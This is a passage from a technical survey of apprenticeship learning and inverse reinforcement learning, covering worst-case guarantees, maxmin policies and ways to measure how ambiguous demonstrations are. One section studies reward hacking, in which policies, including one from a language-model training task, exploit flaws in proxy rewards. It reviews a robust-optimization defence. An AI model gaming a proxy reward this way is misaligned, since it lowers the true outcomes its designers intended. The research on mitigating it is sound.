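Halving ε quadruples the required numbers of iterations and trajectories. The number of features matters much less, since going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the iterations and less than doubles the trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's sample bound is proportional to k ln k, where k is the number of features. It requires about 12,000 trajectories for 10 features and 166,000 for 100, compared with 15,000 for 100 features under Syed and Schapire's bound. Syed and Schapire believe that their sampling analysis also applies to the projection method, so their faster algorithm may not need less data. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and bounds of this type are very loose when there are few demonstrations.

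Syed (2010) gives the full proof in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*. One step appears to drop the factor of 4 that the scores introduce. Restoring it would multiply the required number of iterations by 16 but leave the number of trajectories unchanged.

The guarantee applies to the learner's average return over the lottery. In the example, a learner that draws policy A falls 1 short of the expert if only the second feature matters. Syed shows how to replace the lottery with a single policy. The method averages the discounted visits that the T policies make to each state-action pair, and chooses actions in each state in proportion to those averages. The new policy has the same feature expectations as the lottery, so it has the same return under every allowed reward.

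### What else the guarantee assumes

The full theorem includes four more errors, and ε has to cover them all:

ε ≥ 3ε′ + 2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R / (1 − γ)

The terms ε_F and ε_P cover errors in computing feature expectations and in planning, and more computation can reduce both. ε_H covers the part of each trajectory that the recording cuts off. With γ = 0.9, recordings of 70 steps reduce it to 0.01.

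The last term, which is harder to control, measures how far the true reward is from the nearest allowed weighted sum of the features in the worst state. With γ = 0.9 it is multiplied by 20, so an unmodeled reward of 0.05 per step is enough to reach ε = 1. Adding demonstrations doesn't reduce this term, because the learner's data doesn't include the missing reward.

The learner also has to know how its actions affect the features. For unknown environments, Syed and Schapire sketch a method that estimates the effects of actions the expert takes often and treats every other action as leading to a dead end. But the number of trajectories this method needs grows with the cube of the number of states.

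Even that may fail if the expert sees something that the learner doesn't. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works through a case in which a camera drone films a driver following another car. The driver watches the front car's brake light, which the footage doesn't show, and accelerates when the front car isn't slowing down and holds back when it is. These choices always keep a good distance, so the feature measuring it equals 1 every time. In the footage, accelerating and holding back therefore look equally good, and solving the game gives the result that any policy matches the expert. In fact, a learner that always accelerates keeps a good distance only half the time, and so gets half the expert's return.

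Multiplicative weights also requires a lot of computation, since each of the 9,300 iterations solves a planning problem. Syed also writes the game as a single linear program. Its variables are the discounted visits to each state-action pair and a number y, and it maximizes y while keeping the learner's advantage on every feature at least y. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy with 95% of the expert's return, while multiplicative weights took 2,321 seconds.

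For tasks too large for either, *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) adjusts the policy and the cost function a little after each episode instead of solving a planning problem every time. Over K episodes, the learner's total shortfall from the expert grows as √K, plus a term proportional to K that depends on the number of expert trajectories. The average shortfall therefore falls toward a level that only more demonstrations can lower. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) starts from the same game, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how similar step-by-step updates can solve a version that also rewards randomness in the policy.

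### Features of unknown sign

A designer may not know whether a feature is good or bad. For example, some drivers like the middle lane and others avoid it. Syed and Schapire include both the feature and its negative, so that non-negative weights can express either preference.

This forces v* to zero. If the learner is ahead of the expert on a feature, it is behind by the same amount on the negated feature, and the opponent can put all the weight on whichever of the two has the learner behind. The guaranteed margin is therefore at most zero, and since v* is never negative, v* is exactly zero. To achieve this value, the learner has to match the expert's total on that feature exactly.

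The learner may still improve on other features. In the two-feature game, suppose the designer is unsure about the first feature and adds its negative. The even mixture of A and B now loses to the expert by 0.5 if the first feature is bad. Choosing A one time in three and B otherwise gives totals of (4, 5), which matches the expert on the first feature and gains 1 on the second. No allowed reward makes this policy worse than the expert, and many make it better, even though v* = 0.

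If every feature comes with its negative, the learner has to match the expert's total for every feature, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If every state has its own feature and the negative of that feature, the reward can be any function of the state, and Syed notes that the learner then has to mimic the expert. So any guaranteed improvement comes from what the designer already knows about the reward, not from the demonstrations.

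The units of the features matter less here than they did for regret. Halving the scale of the first feature in the original game changes the best mixture from one-half A to five-ninths A, and v* from 1/2 to 1/3. But rescaling can't change whether v* is positive, because a policy that beats the expert on every feature does so in any units.

### A driving test

Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in a toy simulator with a three-lane highway and random traffic. The speed feature is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the three possible speeds. The collision feature is 0 while the car is touching another car and 0.5 otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 while the car is on the grass and 0.5 otherwise. Higher values are better for all three features.

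| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast expert drives at top speed and ignores collisions. The projection method reproduces this behavior, while multiplicative weights keeps the speed and more than halves the collisions. It doesn't slow down to avoid the rest because the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. The expert is optimal under that reward, so v* = 0 here and the theorem didn't guarantee the improvement the learner made.

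The bad expert drives slowly, aims for other cars and leaves the road on purpose. The learner beats this expert on all three features, so v* is positive, and the demonstrations have almost no influence on how the learner drives.

The example of the car behind the truck helps explain the improvement over the fast expert. Suppose the expert follows the truck, with totals of (0, 0) for speed and "minus grass", while overtaking gives (9, 0). The expert is optimal under a reward that depends only on grass, so v* = 0, and following the truck and overtaking are equally good solutions of the game. A linear program could return either, but multiplicative weights always returns overtaking. The weight on speed shrinks each round but never reaches zero, so overtaking is the best policy every time.

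Syed tested this difference with three more experts in the driving simulator, each the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The table gives average returns over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

| Expert's strength | Expert | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

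Both methods have the same worst-case guarantee. Syed suspects that multiplicative weights does better because it tends to improve the second-worst feature once it can't improve the worst, and so on, but proves this tendency only under extra conditions.

The last row of the driving results sets μ_E to zero, which removes the expert benchmark and gives the policy with the highest worst-case return. Under this policy, the car drives at medium speed and hits nothing. According to Syed, driving any faster would risk collisions, and the reward might depend on collisions alone.

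That result depends on how the designer defined the features. A medium-speed car that never crashes or leaves the road scores (0.75, 0.5, 0.5) at each step, so speed is never its worst feature. Subtracting 0.5 from the speed feature lowers every policy's return by the same amount under any fixed weights, so the policies keep the same ranking. But the car now scores (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), speed is its worst feature, and mixing in a little fast driving, collisions included, raises the worst-case return. If returns are measured relative to a demonstrator's, even a poor driver's, the subtraction cancels out and the guarantee no longer depends on this arbitrary offset.

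### Starting from a guess about the reward

Knowing the sign of each feature is a crude form of prior knowledge. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a rough guess at the whole cost function instead. Inverse optimization extends IRL from behavior in an MDP to observed decisions of any kind. They choose a cost function c that minimizes

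α × (squared distance between c and the guess) + (expert's regret under c)

where α sets how much the guess counts. With α = 0, only the expert's regret remains, and its minimum is v*, so the earlier game is a special case. Junca and Leiva allow each state-action pair any cost between −1 and 1. Without a guess, the value on this set is always zero, because the set includes the all-zero cost function.

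The problem has an equivalent min–max form, which implies a guarantee for every allowed cost function c:

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + α × (squared distance between c and the guess) − (minimum value of the objective)

If the guess is exactly right, the learner does at least as well as the expert, and better whenever the minimum is positive. The guarantee weakens as the true cost function gets further from the guess. Costs here are averages per step, so they lie between −1 and 1. With α = 0.1 and 136 state-action pairs, if the guess is off by 0.1 on every pair, the guarantee allows the learner to do up to 0.136 worse than the expert.

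Junca and Leiva test the method on a shop that can stock up to 15 units and has 136 such pairs. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding one costs 0.5, and each sells for 15. The best policy is to restock to 14 units. The expert behaves as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so keeps too little stock. The guess is 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price. With α = 0.1, the learned policy matches the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it orders one or two units.

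The learned costs are 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. The holding cost is still more than four times the true one, and close to the guess. The policy is therefore good largely because the guess was better than the expert, and Junca and Leiva insist that the guess must come from outside the demonstrations, for example from market prices. In a separate grid test, a large α kept obstacles missing from the guess from showing up in the learned cost. They name the choice of α as an open problem. The guarantee can't be used to choose it, because the loss it allows depends on the unknown distance between the guess and the true cost.

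## Optimizing a policy against the worst consistent reward

Syed and Schapire's game uses demonstrations only as a benchmark, not to narrow the designer's set of allowed rewards. A learner can instead use the demonstrations to shrink the set first, then find the maxmin policy over the remaining rewards. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* shows how to compute this policy. Demonstrations constrain the reward's feature weights, which carry over to any environment with the same features, so the learner doesn't have to act in the expert's environment.

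### A linear program and a planner

Let P_R be the set of consistent weights, and let P_F be the set of feature expectations that some policy achieves in the learner's environment. The learner looks for

the largest z such that z ≤ w · μ for every w in P_R, with μ in P_F

Here z is the return that μ guarantees. On the road with the left lane closed, the car moves freely only on the verge, so every policy has equal totals for speed and grass, (a, a), with a between 0 and 9. The worst consistent weights are 0 on speed and −1 on grass, which give a return of −a. The best policy is therefore to follow the truck (a = 0), which guarantees z = 0.

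An ordinary solver can't handle this linear program directly because it has one constraint for each of infinitely many weight vectors, and writing out P_F takes a variable for every state-action pair. The ellipsoid method can solve it because it needs only a separation oracle to optimize over a convex set. Given a point, the oracle either confirms that the point is in the set or returns a flat boundary with the point on one side and the whole set on the other. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution and queries the oracle at its center. If the oracle returns a boundary, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid that the boundary rules out, draws a smaller ellipsoid around the other half, and repeats.

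An ordinary planner is enough to answer the three questions that come up:

1. Are the weights w consistent? One call to the planner settles this, using the test described earlier.
2. Can any policy achieve μ? If not, there are weights under which μ would return more than the best policy does, and the ellipsoid method searches for them by calling the planner on one w after another. On the closed road, weights of (1, −1) show that totals of (9, 0) are impossible, because they would return 9 when no policy returns more than 0.
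3. Does μ guarantee z? The method finds the consistent weights that minimize w · μ. If the minimum is below z, those weights supply the violated constraint.

The result is an exact maxmin solution in polynomial time, as long as the planner runs in polynomial time. If the search in step 2 finds no weights that rule μ out, μ is a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies the planner has returned. To turn μ into a policy, the learner computes the proportions in this average and draws one of those policies at random, using the proportions as probabilities.

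### Follow the perturbed leader

Running one ellipsoid search inside another is slow, so the paper adds a faster approximate algorithm in which a learner and an imaginary opponent play many rounds. Multiplicative weights worked for Syed and Schapire because their opponent only had to consider one option per feature. Here the options are the corners of P_R, and there can be exponentially many of them. "Follow the perturbed leader" doesn't need a list. Each round has two steps:

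1. The learner adds up the weights the opponent has chosen so far, adds random noise, and computes the best policy for the total.
2. The opponent adds up the feature expectations of the learner's policies, adds random noise, and chooses the consistent weights that make the total return as low as possible.

The noise stops either side from exploiting the other's exact reply. After T rounds, the learner returns the mixture that picks each of its policies with equal probability. With k features and probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the lowest return of this mixture is within

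k² (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

of the best possible. For 5 features and ξ = 0.05, this is 323/√T. After 5,000 rounds the error bound is 4.6. The proof treats each feature total as at most 1, which is true if returns are multiplied by 1 − γ. Returns then lie between −5 and 5, so a bound of 4.6 guarantees almost nothing, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10 million rounds. In practice the algorithm settles much sooner. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, or 3,324 seconds on a desktop computer.

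The planner may also miss the best return by up to η. The consistency test may then accept weights under which the expert falls short of the best return by as much as ε + η. It may also accept two weight vectors but reject their midpoint, so the accepted weights need not form a convex set. The paper proves that the algorithm still works, with an extra loss that the designer can make arbitrarily small by using a more accurate planner. The test never rejects consistent weights, so this error makes the learner more cautious.

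### Why unknown rewards are easier than unknown dynamics

These methods work because return is linear in the reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) compares this case with unknown transition probabilities. Return is not linear in those probabilities, and efficient algorithms usually need an assumption called rectangularity, under which the opponent can choose the probabilities in each state independently of the others. Methods for unknown rewards don't need this assumption. That is useful for learning from demonstrations, where a single weight on grass applies to every patch of grass, so the opponent can't set each patch's reward independently.

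If the set of rewards is a finite list or is defined by a manageable number of linear inequalities, a single linear program finds the maxmin policy. Even finding the lowest return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known, when rewards and transitions are both unknown and the reward can depend on the next state. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

A maxmin policy may need to randomize. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the agent knows that one action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, but not which is which. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0. Choosing between them with equal probability at each step guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 per step, or a discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.9.

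If those two rewards are the only possibilities, the agent can do better by observing its rewards. It can try one action, see whether it is rewarded, and then stay or switch, for an expected total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. But if the set also contains every weighted average of the two, it includes a reward of 0.5 for either action, under which no policy can get more than 5. Grand-Clément proves that observing rewards doesn't improve the worst case for any convex, closed and bounded set. The consistent sets above are convex, so the same applies to them.

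The proof uses the minimax theorem, which also provides a way to check a finished run of follow the perturbed leader. The final mixture's lowest return is at most the maxmin value, and the best return any policy achieves under the opponent's average weights is at least that value. If these two returns are close, the mixture is nearly optimal, even when the general error bound is too loose to show it.

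A maxmin policy also depends on where the agent might start. Suppose only one step counts and an unknown number t lies between 0 and 1. In state A the agent receives 1 − t. In state B it can take 0 or gamble on a reward of 2t − 1. An agent that is sure to start in B refuses the gamble, because the reward could be −1. An agent equally likely to start in either state does best to gamble half the time it is in B, because the gamble's reward is highest when state A's is lowest. This raises its guaranteed average reward to 0.25, from 0 if it never gambled. If it recomputed its policy after starting in B, it would stop gambling and lose the guarantee it had at the start.

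### Unknown terrain and unknown zones

In the first experiment in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, an expert crosses a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The learner must then cross a 50 × 50 grid in which 20% of the squares are a fifth type. The small grid has no squares of this type, so the demonstrations don't constrain its reward weight, which can take any value in the allowed range, down to −1.

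Over 100 runs, the maxmin policy never crosses the fifth terrain and uses the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert. A baseline given the true weights of the four familiar terrains and a random weight between −1 and 0 for the fifth sometimes crosses it. When each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maxmin policy stays further away from squares of the fifth terrain. It still lands on them occasionally, but much less often than the baseline.

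A weight of +1 on the fifth terrain fits the demonstrations as well as a negative weight does, so they don't show that the terrain is bad. The maxmin policy would avoid the terrain even if its true weight were +1, because the designer allowed weights as low as −1. It would cross the terrain if every detour lost more reward than crossing at a weight of −1. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm computes what it should, but it doesn't test whether that much caution is worthwhile.

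The second experiment uses cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 per step. The track has two extra zones. Each step in the blue zone, just left of the center, reduces the reward by 2, and each step in the yellow zone, further to the right, increases it by 2. The learner doesn't know these values. Expert A demonstrates on a track with only the blue zone and Expert B on a track with only the yellow one, and both drift to the right.

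The learner's track has both zones. If it sees only Expert A, it stays in a narrow band slightly right of the center and avoids both zones, because Expert A's demonstrations don't rule out that the yellow one could be harmful. If it sees both experts, it moves over a wider range that extends further right. Both experts constrain the same weights, so demonstrations from two different tracks combine to give a less cautious policy on a third. The theorems don't cover this result because the planner is Q-learning, which learns by trial and error and has no known error bound on this task.

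### Return, regret or the expert's result

We can compare all three losses using the earlier two-route example. The expert takes the top route, which returns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route returns 90 under both.

| Criterion | Top | Bottom | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest advantage over the expert | 0 | −10 | Top |
| Lowest return | 70 | 90 | Bottom |
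| Largest regret | 20 | 10 | Top one time in three |

If the learner takes the top route with probability p, its regret is 10(1 − p) under the first reward and 20p under the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/3, where both equal 20/3, or about 6.7. Randomizing doesn't help under the other two criteria.

The criteria differ only in what they subtract from the learner's return before taking the minimum. The first subtracts the expert's return, the second subtracts nothing, and the third subtracts the best achievable return.

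Now suppose the second reward gives 5 more per step in every state, which adds 50 to the return of both routes when γ = 0.9. The top route then returns 100 under the first reward and 120 under the second, and the bottom route returns 90 and 140. Someone with the second reward still prefers the bottom route by 20 and would behave exactly as before. But the lowest return is now 100 for the top route and 90 for the bottom one, so the maxmin-return policy switches to the top. The regrets and the advantages over the expert don't change, because the extra 50 cancels out.

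The offset of the speed feature caused the same problem in the driving test. Maximizing the lowest return makes sense only if the reward has a meaningful zero point, as money and the number of surviving patients do. When the zero point is arbitrary, regret is the safer criterion.

Worst-case regret is harder to compute than worst-case return when the set of rewards is continuous. For a finite list of rewards, the designer can subtract the best return under each reward from its constraint, and the problem is still a linear program. Over a continuous set, the lowest return is the minimum of a linear function of the reward weights, which is easy to find. Regret, however, is a convex function of the weights, so its largest value lies at a corner of the set, and a solver may have to examine exponentially many corners to find it.

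As in Syed and Schapire's game, another policy can also do at least as well as a maxmin policy under every consistent reward and better under some. On the open road, overtaking and following the truck are both maxmin policies, although overtaking is never worse and usually better. Grand-Clément proves that, for a finite list of rewards, at least one maxmin policy has no such superior alternative. Choosing the maxmin policy with the highest total return over the list gives one. The corners of the consistent set on the open road are the weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, −1). Over these corners, overtaking has a total return of 9 and following the truck has 0, so this rule selects overtaking.

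### Rewards correlated with a proxy

A designer may have no expert but still have a rough idea of the reward, known as a proxy, and a reference policy that behaves acceptably. Optimizing the proxy can produce a policy that exploits its flaws and does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, guard against it by considering every reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy. They measure the correlation over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Then they look for

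max over π of min over R in the set of (return of π under R)

All rewards, including the proxy, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Other values would shift or rescale every return equally, without changing which policy is best. Returns are averages per step, so the reference policy has a return of 0 under every reward in the set.

The minimum has an exact formula. Every reward in the set can be split into two parts:

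R = ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × u

Here u is any reward with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst u is low where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy and high where it spends less. How much harm this does depends on how far the new policy's visits have moved, which the chi-squared divergence χ² measures. To compute it, divide the new policy's visit frequency for each pair by the reference policy's, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's visits. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, then

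lowest return = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

P² is subtracted because u is uncorrelated with the proxy, so changes in behavior that follow the proxy exactly have no effect on the expected value of u.

Suppose a reference driver splits its time equally among three places with proxy scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. One new policy spends all its time in the place that scores 1.22. Another spends two thirds of its time there and one third in the place that scores 0.

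| Policy | P | χ² | Lowest return, ρ = 0.4 | Lowest return, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first place | 1.22 | 2 | −0.16 | 0.79 |
| Two thirds first, one third second | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

With ρ = 0.4, the true values of the three places could be −0.16, 1.30 and −1.14. The place the proxy rates highest would then be slightly worse than average, and the middle one would be the best. The second policy changes its visits exactly in line with the proxy, so its penalty is zero and it beats the reference policy for any positive ρ. Going all the way to the first place is better only when the proxy is very reliable.

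The paper's first theorem guarantees that if the true reward is in the set, and the new policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, the new policy beats the reference policy by at least the lowest return in the formula. The proof is the same single step as for other worst-case guarantees, since the true reward is one member of the set.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compare their method with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty based on the whole of χ². The five tasks have different flaws in their proxies:

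- In traffic merging, the proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes.
- In pandemic control, it leaves out political costs.
- In insulin dosing, it measures the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health.
- In tomato watering, it pays a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In language-model training, it comes from a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

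In the table, 0 is the reference policy's result, and the worst case leaves out pairs that the reference policy doesn't seem to visit.

| Task | ρ | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
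| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO in all five tasks, and it always beats the reference policy under the true reward. ORPO does worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task, which is reward hacking. But ORPO earns more true reward than the max-min policy in three of the tasks, so the max-min policy's extra caution can reduce true reward.

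But every number in the last column is negative. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so copying it would have given a better worst case than any trained policy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these policies improve on the reference policy. They did improve on it, but only because the true rewards in these tests were far from the worst ones in the set.

A second comparison suggests that training stopped well short of the best policy. In the traffic task, the policy trained for ρ = 0.9 has a worst case of −9,330 at that correlation, while the policy trained for ρ = 0.3 has a worst case of −22 there. Nobody has a principled way to choose ρ. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst case, but this doesn't show whether the true reward has that correlation with the proxy.

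A variant for linear rewards does better. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features with non-negative weights, which makes the set much smaller. Its worst case over this set is 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, so it guarantees an improvement under this assumption. However, the true rewards in both tasks include a feature that the proxy lacks. When Liu and colleagues evaluate the same policies with the true reward's features, the worst cases drop to −0.12 and −0.17.

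### Where the reference policy never goes

The theorem must exclude policies that visit state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, because the average, the standard deviation and the correlation are all weighted by the reference policy's visits. Those pairs have zero weight, so a reward could assign any value to one of them, even −1,000,000, and still belong to the set. If a policy visits such a pair even once in a thousand steps, its return has no lower limit. The same problem arises when an AI meets situations unlike any in its tests.

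The formula reflects this, because χ² is infinite for such a policy. But nobody can compute χ² exactly in large tasks, so both methods estimate it with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' visits apart. In the original ORPO code for the traffic task, this network's loss stayed at about 1.4, the value random guessing would give. The estimated penalty for visiting new places was therefore far too small, and the policy visited some. Liu and colleagues trained the network for longer, and their traffic policy made no visits that the network flagged as new. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network flagged nothing for any policy, but it may have missed rare events.

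The tomato task is small enough to count visits directly. The max-min policy spends about 1 step in 100,000 on pairs that the reference policy never visited in the sample, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for a version of ORPO with the better-trained network. On pairs the reference policy did visit, that version of ORPO has the better worst case, −1.09 against −1.37. The max-min policy is therefore safer overall only if the reward on an unvisited pair can be worse than about −13,500, on a scale where the reward's standard deviation is 1.

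Setting a lower limit on the reward makes the worst case finite again, as the limit of −1 did for the fifth terrain in the gridworld. The reference policy's data can't supply this limit, so the designer has to know it from somewhere else.

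## Measuring the error that ambiguous demonstrations leave

The policy with the best worst case can still be bad. On the road with the left lane closed, no policy guarantees a regret below 4.5. Before deploying a policy, a designer needs to know its worst-case regret and whether more feedback would lower it.

Lazzati and Metelli built their framework to answer both questions. Feedback determines the set of consistent rewards, and the application, meaning whatever someone wants to use the reward for, determines the loss and what x can be. They call the smallest worst-case loss anyone can achieve the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that application:

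uninformativeness = min over x of [ max over consistent r of loss(r, x) ]

Computing it doesn't require the true reward, and no cleverer choice of x can lower it.

### One demonstration, four uses

Suppose again that the driver overtakes on the open road and acts optimally. The same demonstration can be sufficient for one application and almost useless for another:

| Application | Loss | Best choice | Uninformativeness |
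|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the driver on the open road | Difference from the driver's return | Overtake | 0 |
| Plan for the open road | Regret | Overtake | 0 |
| Plan for the closed road | Regret | Toss a coin between truck and verge | 4.5 |
| Estimate how much the driver prefers the verge to the truck on the closed road | Error in the estimated difference in return | 0 | 9 |

Only the two closed-road applications depend on the trade-off between speed and grass, which the demonstration doesn't reveal.

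The last two rows concern the same pair of policies, but estimating the strength of a preference is harder than acting on it. If someone asks the driver to choose between the verge and the truck, either answer reduces the planning error to 0. The estimation error falls only to 4.5, because the difference could still be anything from 0 to 9 or from −9 to 0, depending on the answer.

This suggests a way to choose the next question. For each possible question, Lazzati and Metelli find the smallest reduction in uninformativeness that any answer could give, and they pick the question for which this minimum is largest. For planning on the closed road, asking about the verge and the truck guarantees a reduction of 4.5, but watching the driver on the open road again guarantees no reduction, since the driver will probably overtake.

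The environment also limits what feedback can reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that this limit depends on the directions in which the features of possible trajectories differ. On the closed road, speed and grass always have equal totals, so even unlimited feedback reveals only the sum of the two weights. It can't distinguish weights of 0.6 and −0.4 from weights of −0.3 and 0.5, because both pairs sum to 0.2. But on the open road, a driver with the first pair would overtake and a driver with the second would use the verge.

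The earlier framework in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number. It counts feedback as good enough for an application only if every reward consistent with the feedback leads to the same choice. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and two rewards are consistent with the feedback. One gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The feedback fails the test because the two rewards favor different actions, even though taking the first action loses at most 0.1 under either reward.

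Lazzati and Metelli use this example to argue for measuring the loss, but they recommend an equal mixture of the first two actions, which loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 10/11 and loses at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

### Estimating how much one policy is preferred to another

Let D(r) be the return of policy 1 minus the return of policy 2 under reward r. The application is to estimate D under the true reward. If the estimate is x and the true reward is r, the loss is |x − D(r)|.

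Let m be the lowest value of D over the consistent rewards and M the highest. The reward that makes x look worst is always at one of these two extremes, so

worst-case error of x = the larger of (x − m) and (M − x)

Raising x increases the first term and lowers the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at the midpoint:

x = (m + M) / 2, with a worst-case error of (M − m) / 2

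The problem reduces to finding m and M. These two numbers also give the worst-case error of an estimate from any other method.

### How Rob-ReL finds the two extremes

Lazzati and Metelli call their algorithm Rob-ReL, for "robustness for reward learning". It accepts demonstrations from experts whose regret is within a stated tolerance, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. The feedback can come from several environments if they share the same states, actions and number of steps, H. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and returns are totals over the H steps without discounting. The algorithm has four steps:

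1. Count visits in recorded trajectories to estimate how often each policy reaches each state-action pair.
2. Explore every environment that has a demonstration, to learn where actions lead there. The algorithm needs this to compute the best possible return under a candidate reward and check it against the expert's.
3. Search the consistent rewards for the lowest and highest values of D.
4. Return the midpoint and half the width of the interval.

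Step 1 includes the two policies that the user wants to compare, so someone must already have run both in the target environment or know that environment well enough to simulate them.

The search in step 3 is a convex problem because D is linear in the reward and the consistent set is convex. But it is hard to move a reward that has left the set back to the nearest point inside, so Rob-ReL gives each constraint a penalty weight instead. To find m, it repeatedly changes the reward a little to lower D plus the weighted violations, and moves any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it. It then raises the weights of violated constraints and lowers the others, though never below zero. Finally, it averages the rewards from all rounds. The search for M works the same way with the signs reversed.

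The guarantee for Rob-ReL assumes Slater's condition, meaning that some reward satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ξ > 0. Without a margin, a small error in the data could make the constraints contradict one another. Even with a margin, the proof only bounds the error in m or M by 5H/ξ times the error in the estimated returns, which is a factor of 250 for H = 5 and ξ = 0.1.

The condition also excludes the most common assumption in IRL, that the expert is exactly optimal. With a tolerance of zero, the constraint requires the expert's regret to be at most zero, and because regret is never negative, no reward can satisfy it strictly. A user who believes the expert is optimal still has to set a positive tolerance, and ξ can't exceed it.

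With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's true error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported error is within ε of the uninformativeness. The true error is therefore at most the reported error plus 2ε. For S states and A actions, the sufficient number of recorded trajectories per policy grows in proportion to

S × A × H⁵ × log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²)

This bound is polynomial in every quantity, which theorists usually call "efficient", but it can still be very large. With 12 states, three actions, five steps and ε = ξ = 0.1, it comes to about 1.1 billion trajectories before constants and logarithms. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

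### Alice's preferences on a three-lane road

Lazzati and Metelli test the algorithm on a small simulated road with three lanes. Each position is empty or holds a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated person, Alice, values these objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The algorithm isn't given these values and has to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, over five steps. Steering sometimes fails and leaves the car in its lane. The true difference is 0.39.

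The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's values: one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories. After 1,200 iterations, which take a few seconds on a laptop, it finds

- m = −0.62 and M = 1.02
- estimate = (−0.62 + 1.02) / 2 = 0.20
- worst-case error = (1.02 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.82

The actual error is 0.19, well within the bound. Many IRL methods use whichever consistent reward their optimizer happens to reach. Here, such a method could have an error of 1.64 if it picked the reward that gives M and the true reward was the one that gives m.

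However, the interval from −0.62 to 1.02 contains zero. Steering left scores higher under some rewards that fit all six pieces of feedback, so the feedback doesn't even determine which policy Alice prefers. The estimate of 0.20 is positive only because the interval extends further above zero than below it.

Someone who only has to choose a policy is better off. Always steering right loses at most 0.62 compared with the better of the two policies. Steering right with probability 0.62 and left otherwise loses less than 0.4 on average, whichever consistent reward is true.

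The experiment uses the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it tests the search in step 3 but not the sample guarantee. A separate calculation on a fine grid of rewards gives similar extremes.

More feedback or a tolerance below the demonstration's current 1 could narrow the interval. But too low a tolerance would exclude Alice's reward, and the actual error could then exceed the reported one. Lazzati and Metelli accept a stricter assumption if it seems realistic, and otherwise conclude that the data can't support the application.

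### Why the safest reward may be an inconsistent one

Sometimes we have to choose a reward function, perhaps because nobody knows yet what it will be used for. The safest choice can be a reward that the feedback has already ruled out, even though the true reward is among those consistent with the feedback.

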